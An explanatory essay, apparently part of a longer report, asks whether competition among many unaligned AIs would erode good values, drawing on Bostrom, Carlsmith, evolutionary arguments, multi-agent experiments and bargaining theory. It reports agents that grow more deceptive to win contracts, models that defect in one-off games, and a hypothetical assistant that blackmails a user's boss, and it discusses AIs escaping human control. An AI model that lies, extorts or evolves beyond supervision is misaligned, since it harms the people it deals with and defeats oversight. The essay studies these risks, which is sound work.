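Bostrom had already considered whether agents could invest now and enjoy the results later, and he found reasons to doubt it. Property rights might fail, letting more ruthless agents rob the others. The patient agents' own preferences might change over time, or their descendants might not share them. And good lives in the far future are a public good, so agents may leave it to others to provide them. Robbery is a less serious threat to good agents that keep up with their rivals, but a lineage that puts off living well for a million years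 could still lose its original values in that time.

In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, objected that equal influence doesn't guarantee a good outcome, for example if some opportunities have to be taken early. Dai also doubted that people could copy strategies too subtle for them to understand. This second objection matters most when AIs have to defer to slower human judgment, a handicap that an unaligned AI that happened to have good goals wouldn't have.

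### Rivals who like the waste

Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" made the fear of competition famous among people who think about AI. Moloch is a god to whom worshippers sacrificed their children, and Alexander uses the name for competition that makes everyone sacrifice what they care about. In notes on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, reproduced on Slate Star Codex Abridged, Alexander argues that harsh competition among minds that can edit themselves and one another would remove everything that isn't economically productive, including love, family and hobbies. Hanson, whose book imagines a similar world, thinks such a world might not be so bad.

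Carlsmith thinks that "Meditations on Moloch" treats two problems as one, though they need different solutions. In the first kind of competition, everybody ends up worse off than they could have been. In an arms race, for instance, each side would rather have a small arsenal and spend the savings on something else, but each arms because the other does. A wasteful race to settle space is similar. Nobody wants the waste, so everyone has a reason to support an agreement that prevents it. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that advanced agents will reach such agreements, because technology should make commitments easier to trust.

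The harder problem is a rival that gains an advantage because of what it values. The clearest case is an AI with *locust-like values*, which wants to grow and consume resources for their own sake. When it reaches a galaxy, it might burn all of it to get to the next one 1 per cent faster. A paperclip maximizer wouldn't do that, since it wants the galaxy for paperclips, and it would gladly sign a treaty against such waste, but an AI with locust-like values has no reason to sign. If that AI also likes building weapons, nobody can negotiate an end to the arms race either.

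How much locusts would gain depends on how much faster they grow than everyone else. Suppose a locust-like lineage starts with one ten-thousandth of the resources, and everyone else grows by 10 per cent a period. If the locusts grow by 10.1 per cent, their share will still be negligible when there are no stars left to claim. If they grow by 12 per cent, they will hold about 45 per cent of the stars and will have burned much of what they took. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk estimated an 80 per cent chance or so that space is much easier to defend than to attack, and concluded that ignoring locusts entirely would lose about a fifth of the future's value on average.

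Carlsmith also lists less exotic ways for good agents to fall behind:

- They may refuse to lie, steal or break promises.
- They may have fragile humans to protect.
- They may spend resources checking that their successors share their values, when a rival doesn't care what its successors want.
- The most competitive strategy may involve mass suffering, which an agent that hates suffering can't copy without defeating its own purpose.

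An audience member objected that many handicaps could affect bad agents as well as good ones. Carlsmith conceded that he gets to pick the rival, that the locust is an odd case chosen to make the assumption fail, and that real competition might never produce one. He thinks there is some pressure in that direction, though, because an agent that starts to value power for itself, rather than for what it can achieve, may gain a small advantage. He later regretted the word "locust" because it makes such agents sound like mindless pests, when they would have to be superintelligent and keep learning to cross space and beat intelligent rivals. He is unsure how bad their world would be, and suggests that it might inspire the same mixed feelings that nature does today.

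### What it would take to stop the erosion

Bostrom considers two remedies: stop ruthless agents from arising, or change the rules so that ruthlessness doesn't pay.

Error-correcting codes can make copying software almost perfect, but AI agents also change when they learn, upgrade themselves or combine modules in new ways. Preventing every unwanted change might require a static society that bans experiments. Prevention would also come too late if some of the starting agents were already willing to copy themselves without limit and give up all leisure.

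Bostrom therefore prefers changing the rules, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidizing whole, conscious minds. A single country or coalition couldn't sustain this policy because it would grow more slowly than rivals that cared only about output. Selection would then continue among powers instead of individuals. Powers that foresaw this might drop the policy before any rival overtook them. Only a singleton, which has no outside competitors, could protect good lives indefinitely.

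A singleton could also emerge from war. Advanced agents might be able to commit permanently and verifiably to an alliance, and rival alliances would compete for members. Some agents with good values might join the winning side in return for an irrevocable guarantee of safety. Bostrom regards war as a destructive and dangerous way to reach a singleton that agents could have created by agreement.

He doesn't claim that the bleak futures are likely, only that there is no strong reason to rule them out. He also warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Carlsmith shares this fear, since stopping locusts could mean limits on reproduction, settlement in space, weapons and even research. He compares the enforcers to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. The authority might also be incompetent and stifle everything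 new. Carlsmith still concludes that the best futures would probably need a good deal of this control.

Like the case for joint funding, Bostrom's argument supports an enforceable agreement among many AIs, provided that enough of them care about good lives to make the agreement protect them. None of this supports a single unaligned optimizer, which would be safe from rivals but would protect good lives only if its goal included them.

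Many unaligned AIs would have good reason to agree on part of this programme. A paperclip maximizer and a forest maximizer would both lose galaxies to locusts, so both would spend resources to suppress them. Neither would spend resources to preserve friendship or art among other agents. A coalition of unaligned AIs could therefore suppress locusts while doing nothing to prevent the more gradual loss that worries Bostrom.

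### Would AIs evolve as living things do?

Bostrom and Carlsmith mostly discuss which agents would win a long competition. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AIs much sooner, while companies are still developing them. Boudry and Friederich explain in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that his argument relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, some variants must survive and spread better than others, and offspring must inherit the traits that made their parents successful. Hendrycks argues that competing AI systems meet all three. Selection usually produces selfish creatures, and altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as among relatives or partners who can return a favour. He doubts that these circumstances would hold between advanced AIs and humans. AI generations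 are also very short, so AIs could evolve quickly.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs may technically meet Lewontin's conditions, but argue that evolution can be Darwinian to different degrees. Typical natural selection works blindly, through many small changes passed from parent to child, whereas AI developers borrow ideas from competitors, replace whole designs at once, and choose deliberately which variants to keep. Boudry and Friederich think this is more like the domestication of animals, in which breeders can select for docility. A fiercely competitive market can therefore produce obedient AIs if customers want them.

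*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, which disputes that an AI would have a single goal, argues that living things have a drive to dominate because their ancestors competed for food and mates. Companies and users select AIs for usefulness, so AIs are more likely to flatter people than to seek dominance. But the paper accepts that a helpful AI might dig up compromising information about a user's boss and use it for blackmail to save the user's job. It relies on developers to train such behaviour away.

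Both arguments depend on humans continuing to control which AIs get copied. They are reasons to think that humans might keep control, but they are much less reassuring about what happens if humans lose it. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that superintelligent AIs could evolve in a truly Darwinian way and become a grave danger if they "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry describes Darwinian selection as a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, whereas he thinks the argument from instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions.

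Boudry's opponents in a 2026 exchange agree with him about feral AIs. That April, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned of "evolvable AI", meaning systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) recounts their distinction between "breeder" settings, which humans control, and open "ecosystem" settings. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) note that Boudry agrees uncontrolled evolution would be very dangerous and mainly thinks they overstate how close it is. A world controlled by many unaligned AIs would be an ecosystem setting, since humans would not control how the AIs evolved.

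Boudry and Friederich's argument still has some force there, because AIs would presumably design their own successors. An AI that wanted to keep its goals could copy them exactly. This would prevent new and more ruthless goals from appearing by accident, but it wouldn't stop selection among existing goals. In the earlier example, neither lineage ever changes, but the slower one still loses ground.

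### Could competition create good values?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge gave the most developed case for optimism in a December 2025 keynote. He begins with plankton, which are hugely diverse even though they compete fiercely for light in an almost uniform ocean. If competition always favoured a single best design, one species should have replaced all the others long ago. Part of the reason this hasn't happened is that an organism has limited energy and can't be good at everything, so it helps to specialize. Each new species also creates opportunities for others, such as those that feed on it.

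One of these effects is called *frequency-dependent selection*. When one type becomes common, other types gain more by specializing against it, and its advantage shrinks. If this happened among AIs, the slower lineage in the earlier example might lose ground only until its rival became common enough to attract specialized enemies. Its share would then settle at some level above zero. Carlsmith similarly doubts that competitors can be ranked on a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land.

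Frequency-dependent selection protects rare strategies, which is a good reason to think many kinds of agent would survive, but a weaker reason to think anything valuable would. It wouldn't protect a taste for poetry unless that taste brought some advantage. The same harsh competition has shaped every species of plankton, and none puts many resources into anything that doesn't help it survive.

Millidge answers that many human values do bring a competitive advantage. A group that cooperates can defeat individuals who fight one another. Friendship and love support cooperation, anger leads people to punish cheats, and curiosity drives useful exploration. Honesty, justice and liberalism let large groups work together. On this view, human values came from competition as harsh as anything Alexander fears, so harsh competition does not always destroy value. Other animals have versions of the same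 drives, and AIs might reinvent them.

Human history is weaker evidence than it looks that competition preserves good values. Bostrom points out that observers can only find themselves on planets where evolution produced observers, so our past can't show how reliably evolution leads to minds like ours. Traits that helped our ancestors, who reproduced slowly, may also not help software that copies itself in seconds.

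Millidge expects cooperative values to evolve under certain conditions. Agents need roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them. They must gain from working together, meet repeatedly, and remember who cheated. They must also be unable to calculate the best move in every situation, because values such as "never steal" are shortcuts for agents who can't. He admits that AIs may not meet these conditions. The gaps in power between them could be enormous, they might have little to trade, and they might be clever enough to work out when betrayal would benefit them. If they could read one another's minds, cheating might become impossible, and the values that evolved to prevent it would have no purpose. They might also merge into larger minds until only one was left. Millidge hopes that such a mind would have broadly appealing values, because it would have to persuade others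 to join.

The sharpest objection in the comments concerns the value of this cooperation. The commenter distinguishes caring about a friend for the friend's own sake from treating someone as a friend because it is useful. Useful habits can disappear overnight, as when a child who always asks for a lift learns to drive. An AI that cooperated out of habit or calculation would betray its partner as soon as it stood to gain, and the commenter sees no value in such a partnership continuing into the far future. Another commenter argued similarly that corporations have reputations and keep agreements, but a world containing only corporations would be dead. A third noted that human kindness developed among people of similar power, and that humans have treated weaker species much worse.

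Selection might still favour genuine concern over calculation, for example if AIs could inspect one another's goals. They would prefer partners that truly cared about them, which would be safer to deal with than ones waiting for a chance to cheat. But an unbreakable contract would make a calculating AI just as safe. Competition would then preserve genuine concern only if caring took fewer resources than enforcing contracts, which becomes less likely as AIs get better at making binding agreements.

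## What have experiments with competing AI agents found?

Since 2024, several research groups have run experiments in which language-model agents compete, the losers are removed and the winners are copied. These experiments are the nearest thing to a test of whether competition would eliminate good values, but the test is indirect. The winners pass on a written prompt, a strategy or a choice of model, while the weights of the underlying models stay the same. Selection therefore changes how the agents behave but not whatever goals the models acquired in training.

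### Generosity over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had twelve copies of one model play a game in pairs. In each round, one agent in each pair could give some of its resources to the other, which received twice the amount given. Everyone gets richer if everyone gives, but each agent does better by keeping what it has. No two agents met twice, though a donor could see how the recipient had treated its last partner. After twelve rounds, the six richest agents stayed for the next generation, joined by six new agents that had read the survivors' strategies and written their own.

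Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet grew more generous over ten generations in three runs out of five. GPT-4o populations grew poorer in all five, and several Gemini 1.5 Flash populations improved before cooperation collapsed. In the three successful Claude runs, first-generation agents gave away 50 to 54 per cent of their resources on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population needs to start above some threshold of generosity to become more generous, though five runs are too few to establish one.

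The researchers also couldn't tell how much of the change came from selection. Claude's new agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, and GPT-4o's were often less generous. A population could therefore have become more or less generous even if the survivors had been picked at random.

### A market that charged only for length

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment that could separate these effects. Each population had 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936).

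Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, they paid a 500-unit fine for each wrong answer. In the other, there was no fine, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. The researchers removed any agent whose balance fell below zero. To replace it, they picked one of the five most profitable survivors and had Claude rewrite its prompt "with variation". The researchers did not tell the agents the payment rule or whether their answers were right, and the agents had no memory of earlier rounds.

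Over ten runs of each market, average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent in the market that fined wrong answers. In the market that charged only for tokens, it fell from 37 to 10 per cent, and the average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160. The surviving prompts included "You are a rigorous mathematics assistant" in the market with fines, and "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory" in the other.

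Accuracy collapsed because the model does hard sums by writing out its working. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and output length correlated at 0.82, so an agent that wrote less saved money but made more mistakes. Biologists call such characteristics correlated traits, since selection on one also changes the other.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a *neutral condition* without payments or bankruptcies. In each round they removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents, so any trend would come from the rewriting rather than from selection. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent. The rise wasn't statistically significant with only ten runs, but it suggests that rewriting alone may make prompts more elaborate. Selection may therefore explain only part of the rise to 94 per cent in the first market. The collapse in the second market is stronger evidence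 of selection, because rewriting seemed to push accuracy the other way.

Bostrom worries that competition would remove whatever people value, and the loss of accuracy in this experiment suggests how that could happen. Accuracy used resources and earned nothing, so the agents lost it even though none decided to give it up and the researchers never penalized it. AIs could lose their concern for good lives in the same way if agents that had it used even slightly more resources than agents that didn't.

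Selection also reduced variety. In eight of the ten runs where tokens cost money, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition. If the founders had differed in their goals, 20 independent chances of good values would have been reduced to one. The surviving goal would have been whichever one accompanied the cheapest behaviour, regardless of its merits.

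The pressure was much harsher than in the earlier example of two lineages racing for the stars, where the slower one just ended up with fewer stars. An agent that wrote 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in about five rounds. Even at the end, the average agent was losing 60 units a round.

The collapse also depended on customers who kept paying for wrong answers. Pilgrim and colleagues expect bad agents to do worse where buyers check the work. *Economy of Minds* (2026) describes a simulated economy in which agents earned money by contributing to solutions that brought a reward. In one run, the agents that carried out the work had the most descendants, and the population built up useful routines without a central organizer. Selection preserved useful abilities because someone paid for results, but few buyers would pay an AI to care about the welfare of strangers in another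 galaxy.

### Does lying win contracts?

Carlsmith counts a refusal to lie among the handicaps that good agents might have. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evolving Deception* by having agents from six models compete for contracts in 50 invented business scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile of its true abilities, costs and timelines. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only the bidders' claims, and an auditor, who could compare those claims with the profiles. After a session, an agent reflected on what had happened and rewrote its own instructions.

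When the researchers hadn't mentioned deception, the six models each won 2–10 per cent of contracts before the rewriting and 20–48 per cent afterwards. The share of turns with a false claim rose for every model, from 36–64 per cent to 48–78 per cent. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once most agents use it, no rare alternative can spread.

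Their experiment doesn't establish that. Each agent rewrote its instructions only once, nobody copied the winners, and the researchers never introduced honest agents into a population of liars to see whether honesty would spread. Also, 84 to 94 per cent of sessions already contained at least one false claim before the rewriting, yet the agents nearly always lost. They must therefore have learned something besides lying, such as how to make a better pitch.

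The researchers also steered some agents towards honesty as they rewrote their instructions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then won every contract. But by the auditor's count it still made more than five false claims a session, so it is a poor example of an honest winner. Instructions that favoured deception also worked better across nine unfamiliar scenarios, where Qwen3-Max won every time with them and 67 per cent of the time with instructions meant to encourage honesty. The experiment gives some reason to think that lying helps a seller when the buyer can't check its claims and will never deal with it again, but AIs that traded for millions of years would seldom face those conditions.

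### Large groups and small ones

Selfish behaviour can also ruin something that a whole population shares. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant from one of three companies. Each user told the assistant to act either selfishly or for the benefit of the group. Over 2,000 generations, users compared their earnings with those of another user chosen at random, and tended to adopt that user's model and instruction if that user had earned more. Imitation depended on earnings here, whereas many of Vaid's agents copied a cheat even after a reviewer had rejected it.

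In one of their games, each member of a group has one unit to keep or contribute. Contributions double, and the whole group shares them equally. A contributor gets back half a unit in a group of four, but only 0.03 units in a group of 64. In groups of 64, 89 per cent of users ended up with selfish assistants, and welfare was 4 per cent on a scale from 0, where nobody ever contributes, to 100, where everybody always does. In groups of four, 40 per cent of users kept assistants that acted for the group, and welfare was 65 per cent. The difference was even larger in a game about harvesting a resource that grows back, where welfare was 91 per cent in groups of four and 15 per cent in groups of 64.

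This is probably because cooperators sometimes end up together by chance, and such groups do very well. If half the population cooperates, a random group of four has a 1 in 16 chance of containing only cooperators. For a group of 64, the chance is about 1 in 18 quintillion, so cooperators almost always have free riders among them.

In Forethought's model of moral public goods, by contrast, adding agents generally helps. Each contribution there benefits every agent by the same amount, so the total benefit grows with the population, whereas a contribution in Willis and colleagues' game is worth two units in total, however many share it. Forethought's agents can also sign contracts or pay taxes. Willis and colleagues' assistants could neither talk nor identify one another, and each saw only how many members had contributed in the last round. An assistant could punish a free rider only by no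 longer contributing, which hurt everyone. Their result is therefore a warning about large, anonymous populations without institutions, but much weaker evidence about a few great powers that know one another well.

### Scarcity and competition for mates

How agents treat each other may also depend on what they lose by falling behind. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, put 16 agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a grid where they could gather food, trade, attack one another or move. Each agent used up a fixed amount of food every turn and died when it ran out. When that amount was two units, the agents made 11 trades in one game and 12 in another. They made 12 trades at four units, 29 at five, 16 at six and 8 at seven. Pasichnyk concludes that moderate hardship encourages cooperation and that extreme hardship destroys it.

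The peak depends on a single game, since Pasichnyk ran most settings only once. Much of the decline at the harsh end also happened because the agents had died. At a cost of seven the game lasted 20 turns instead of 60, but 9.5 per cent of the agents' actions were social, compared with 8.4 per cent at the supposed peak. Social behaviour disappeared only in a separate set of games, which had even higher costs and lasted 5 to 12 turns.

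In another game, food was easy to get and agents competed for mates rather than food. Eight "providers" could propose reproduction, and eight "choosers" could accept or refuse. There were no attacks, compared with 76 and 85 in the two survival games with the same food cost. If the difference is real, AIs that compete to grow fastest might be much less violent than AIs that compete to stay alive. But this was one game, with a smaller grid, fewer turns and a different set of possible actions. It produced only three offspring, and no strategies passed from one game to the next, so there was little opportunity for selection.

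### Cooperation that resists invaders

The best evidence for optimism about many competing AIs comes from games in which agents can respond to a particular partner's behavior. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting always earns more points in a single round, but over many rounds players can punish defectors and reward cooperators.

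Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, asked four models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for matches of 1,000 rounds. The strategies then competed in populations of twelve agents. Agents with higher scores reproduced more often and replaced others, until every agent had the same attitude. When eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive, aggression took over in 12 to 65 per cent of runs across the twelve combinations of model and prompt style. It would have taken over in 67 per cent if attitude made no difference to scores, so it did worse than chance in every combination.

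The scores for Claude Sonnet 4.6 show why. Its aggressive strategies earned about 1 point a round from one another, while its cooperative ones earned about 3. The cooperative strategies also lost almost nothing to aggressors, because they retaliated. If every agent plays every other, a cooperator in the population with eight aggressors averages about 2.2 points a round, and an aggressor averages about 1.3. Cooperators can therefore spread even when they start as a small minority. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the test with four Chinese models. Under the plainest prompt, aggressive strategies that started as a third of the population took over in 1 per cent of runs for Qwen3-Max and 9 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

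Two changes weakened the cooperators. The first was noise, a 10 per cent chance that each move would come out as its opposite. With noise, populations that began with eight aggressors became wholly aggressive in 52 to 77 per cent of runs. Retaliation works badly when agents can't tell an accident from an attack. But the noise mostly just removed the cooperators' advantage, since the rate of aggressive takeover exceeded the aggressors' 67 per cent starting share in only three of the twelve combinations.

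The other change was to let models criticize and improve their own strategies. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this raised the share of runs that ended in aggression from 12 to 59 per cent. However, the improved "aggressive" strategies earned 2.4 points a round from one another instead of 1, so they must have been cooperating most of the time, and they spread partly by becoming less aggressive. These populations contained strategies from only one model, and no new strategies appeared during a run, so cooperators never faced an invader designed to exploit them.

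*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four games in which selfishness pays, including the prisoner's dilemma. In one-off games, the five newer models defected almost every time. The researchers then compared several sets of rules that could make cooperation worthwhile. Players could meet the same partner repeatedly, sign contracts to pay one another for certain actions, or hand their decision to a mediator with a published plan, such as cooperating only with others who had also delegated. The players proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

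To simulate selection, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and, over 1,000 steps, increased the share of whichever earned more. The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

| Rules | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| One-off game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
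| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The same kind of selection therefore made cooperation almost universal under some rules but almost eliminated it when those rules were absent. In the one-off games, selection drove out GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated about half the time. A reputation system, which let players see how new partners had treated others, raised average payoffs only to between 0.23 and 0.32. The researchers couldn't apply their selection test to that system.

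These results support the view that many self-interested AIs could live together productively, particularly if they interact repeatedly. They don't show that the outcome would be good for anyone else. Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximize its own points, and most of the reasons the models gave for cooperating were about self-interest. Two paperclip maximizers with a contract would cooperate for the same reasons. The researchers also proved that everyone defecting remains a stable outcome under all of these rules, so the rules don't guarantee cooperation.

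Deception may also help agents less when they can inspect one another. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), agents wrote programs that played for them and could read the opponent's program. Agents told to deceive tried to exploit their opponents more often, but didn't substantially outscore them. In a separate test, the best model was right about 88 per cent of the time when it predicted from a program's code whether the program would always cooperate with a cooperator. These were short programs for simple games, and reading the goals of a superintelligent rival would be far harder.

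### Would it matter if the agents understood the selection?

In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, neither the agents nor the model that rewrote their prompts knew which behaviour was profitable. The result arises at the level of the population, and intelligence alone doesn't change it unless the agents foresee the loss and act to prevent it. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) reaches a related conclusion using a mathematical model in which selection favours whatever conduct the environment rewards.

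Superhuman agents in the same market could foresee this. They would notice that tokens cost money, keep their answers short while that was true, and reason at length again afterwards. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption requires this kind of patience. The agents might also break the link between cost and accuracy, since a simple calculator can do these sums perfectly at almost no cost. They couldn't do the same for every trait, because some, such as creating good lives, take resources that an agent could delay spending but would still need.

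Better understanding could also make AIs lose their concern for others sooner. The newer models in *CoopEval* recognized that defecting gives a higher payoff in a one-off game and defected, while the less calculating GPT-4o kept cooperating until selection removed it. An AI that understood exactly how much its concern for others was holding it back might delete that concern long before a rival overtook it, as Bostrom feared whole powers would do.

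The experiments provide even less evidence about whether rival AIs could make agreements binding. Tewolde and colleagues' agents wrote their own contracts, but the researchers' software enforced them. Bostrom's remedy for ruinous competition and Forethought's case for joint funding both need a way to enforce agreements among the world's most powerful agents, and none of these experiments required the agents to build one.

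None of these experiments selected among ultimate goals. A more direct test would include some agents that spend part of their income on something no customer pays for. The researchers would tell all the agents the rules, let them postpone that spending, and allow treaties that only the agents could enforce. If the costly concern survived for hundreds of generations, that would be evidence against Bostrom's fear, at least for agents of that ability. If it disappeared, the records might show whether the agents had been outcompeted or had persuaded themselves to abandon it.

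## Would rival AIs fight or threaten each other, and at what cost?

AIs in control of the world would have no researchers to enforce their contracts, and any of them could try to take by force what it couldn't get by agreement. On a linear view, even small losses from such conflict would make a future with many unaligned AIs worse than an otherwise equally valuable future with a single one.

### Why rational agents usually settle

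War destroys things that both sides want, so two enemies could always do better by agreeing on the likely result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon used a simple model to ask why rational leaders sometimes fight anyway.

Suppose AIs A and B both want a resource worth 1. If they fought, A would win all of it with probability 0.6, and each would lose 0.1 in the war. A can then expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better than war for both. In general, if A wins with probability p, and A and B would lose a and b in the war, both prefer any split that gives A between p − a and p + b.

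The width of this range equals the two sides' combined losses from the war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. Fearon measures these losses relative to the value of the prize. If two AIs were fighting over a thousand galaxies and each expected to lose only one, A's acceptable share would run from 59.9 to 60.1 per cent. A deal would still be possible, but a small misjudgement could make them miss it. The model counts only losses that the fighters care about, so the deaths of humans or other conscious bystanders wouldn't widen the range unless at least one of the AIs cared about them.

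Fearon assumes that neither side likes gambling. If each AI's satisfaction were instead the square of its share, it would prefer an even chance of everything to a certain half. A would then hold out for at least 71 per cent and B for at least 55 per cent, so no split could satisfy both. A lottery that gave A the whole prize with a probability of 0.6, and B the whole prize otherwise, could satisfy both because each would have the same chance of winning as in a war, without the losses from fighting.

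Lotteries also help when the prize can't be divided. Fearon's example is the dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which led to the Franco-Prussian War. He doubts that such cases explain many wars, because rulers can usually add money or other issues to the bargain, or draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006), another political scientist, argues that acceptable bargains exist even when the prize is indivisible, but the loser of a lottery may fight anyway. Most unaligned AIs would compete for matter, energy and territory, which are easy to divide.

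### Why they might fight anyway

Suppose A and B each believe they have a 0.8 chance of winning. Each then expects 0.7 from war, and no split gives both that much. Fearon argues that rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so this disagreement means at least one of them knows something the other doesn't, such as how good its weapons are. Talking may not help, because each side gains by exaggerating its strength.

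AIs might be able to prove their strength by letting rivals inspect their code and factories, whereas human leaders can only assert theirs. If inspection were safe, strong AIs would welcome it, and refusing would suggest weakness. But some advantages disappear once a rival knows about them. An AI with a secret way into its rival's computers can't prove this without giving the rival a chance to block it. Two AIs might also study the same facts and still disagree about how a war would go, because wars are complicated. Greater intelligence might not settle such disagreements, since each AI would be predicting an opponent as clever as itself.

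Promises are harder to rely on when power is shifting. Suppose A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war today, but B is growing so fast that A's chance will soon be 0.2. If A fights now, it can expect 0.5 of the prize after losses from the war. If it waits, B will have no reason to leave it more than 0.3. Suppose a tenth of the prize's value comes from using it before the shift. Even if B let A have the whole prize until then, A would get only 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37. B would promise A a permanent 0.55 to avoid a war now, but nothing would make B keep that promise later, so A attacks.

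A first-strike advantage can have the same effect. If either of two AIs would have a 0.8 chance of winning by attacking first, each expects 0.7 from a surprise attack after losses from fighting, and again no split satisfies both. Powell counts both cases among the commitment problems in which large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war. Rival AIs could easily face such shifts, since one might suddenly become much more capable, and a cyberattack may work best as a surprise.

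Forethought's iron-clad contracts would solve these problems, because B could bind itself before the shift. But the ability to make unbreakable commitments is itself dangerous, as DiGiovanni explains in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that works on preventing catastrophic conflict between powerful AIs. Suppose two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource, and neither can immediately check what the other has done. Both might lock in the demand before finding out, and then neither could back down. AIs in different star systems would wait years for such news.

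More AIs also means more pairs that could fail to reach a peaceful settlement. Suppose every pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going to war, and a war destroys a fifth of what the two AIs own. Five equal AIs form 10 pairs, and on average they lose less than a thousandth of all resources. A hundred equal AIs form 4,950 pairs, and they lose about 2 per cent on average, even though each war involves a smaller share of resources. This probably exaggerates the effect of adding AIs, because AIs far apart would have less to fight about than neighbours.

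### Extortion and executed threats

Unlike a trade, which leaves both parties better off than if they had never met, a threat is meant to leave the victim worse off. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares a lot about animal mistreatment and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world would have been better without her.

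Threats can take few resources to carry out. Suppose an extortionist can spend a hundredth of a galaxy on something its victim considers as bad as losing ten galaxies, and demands five galaxies not to do it. The victim does better by giving in. The extortionist gains nothing by carrying out the threat after a refusal, so it has to commit itself in advance. It still comes out ahead if 99 victims out of 100 refuse, because the five galaxies it gets from the other one are enough to carry out 500 threats. But it would also have done 99 of the things its victims most wanted to avoid.

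Threatening an agent that is known never to give in is pointless, so never giving in is a defence if the extortionist learns of the policy in time. A participant in the online discussion of *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* points out that the extortionist may already have committed itself to the threat, when it still expected the victim to have some other policy.

Even a few executed threats could make the future worse than an empty universe. Suppose AIs with good values use a tenth of all resources well and the rest goes to paperclips, so the future is worth 0.1. If a unit of resources can create a hundred times as much bad as good, executed threats that use a thousandth of all resources would cancel out everything the good AIs achieve. Forethought thinks bads might weigh this heavily because suffering may matter more than happiness or take fewer resources to produce, or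 because there may be a limit to how good the world can be but not to how bad. If goods and bads have separate limits of equal size, executed threats could cancel out all the good, as the AIs that cause suffering did in the earlier example.

This danger comes partly from the presence of AIs with good values. A staple maximizer extorting a paperclip maximizer would threaten to melt paperclips, which wouldn't hurt anyone. A threat to cause suffering works only on an agent that minds suffering, such as an AI with good values or one that cares about its own experiences. So the AIs that make a divided future valuable also give others a reason to create what those AIs most hate. Forethought adds that agents with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats themselves, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

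### Could the AIs prevent it?

Forethought concludes that preventing such threats is worth a lot of effort and sacrifice, but says little about how to do it. A legal system could ban extortion, but Forethought doubts that every group would agree to an effective ban or that the ban would last. An AI that was good at extortion would presumably lose by agreeing to one. There is also little public research on threats, partly because learning about them can make people more likely to use them.

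The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018) proposes that an agent add a meaningless *surrogate goal* to the things it cares about, so that others will threaten that instead. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of making an AI agent care about preventing people from burning money. An extortionist can then threaten to burn money, and if the bargaining fails, the extortionist burns money instead of causing suffering. For this to work, the agent has to care slightly more about the surrogate than about its real goal. It should also give in as often as before, so that the extortionist loses nothing by switching targets.

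DiGiovanni treats this as one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how agents bargain that makes all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. In another kind, the AIs make the same demands they would have made anyway, but if they can't agree, they simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting.

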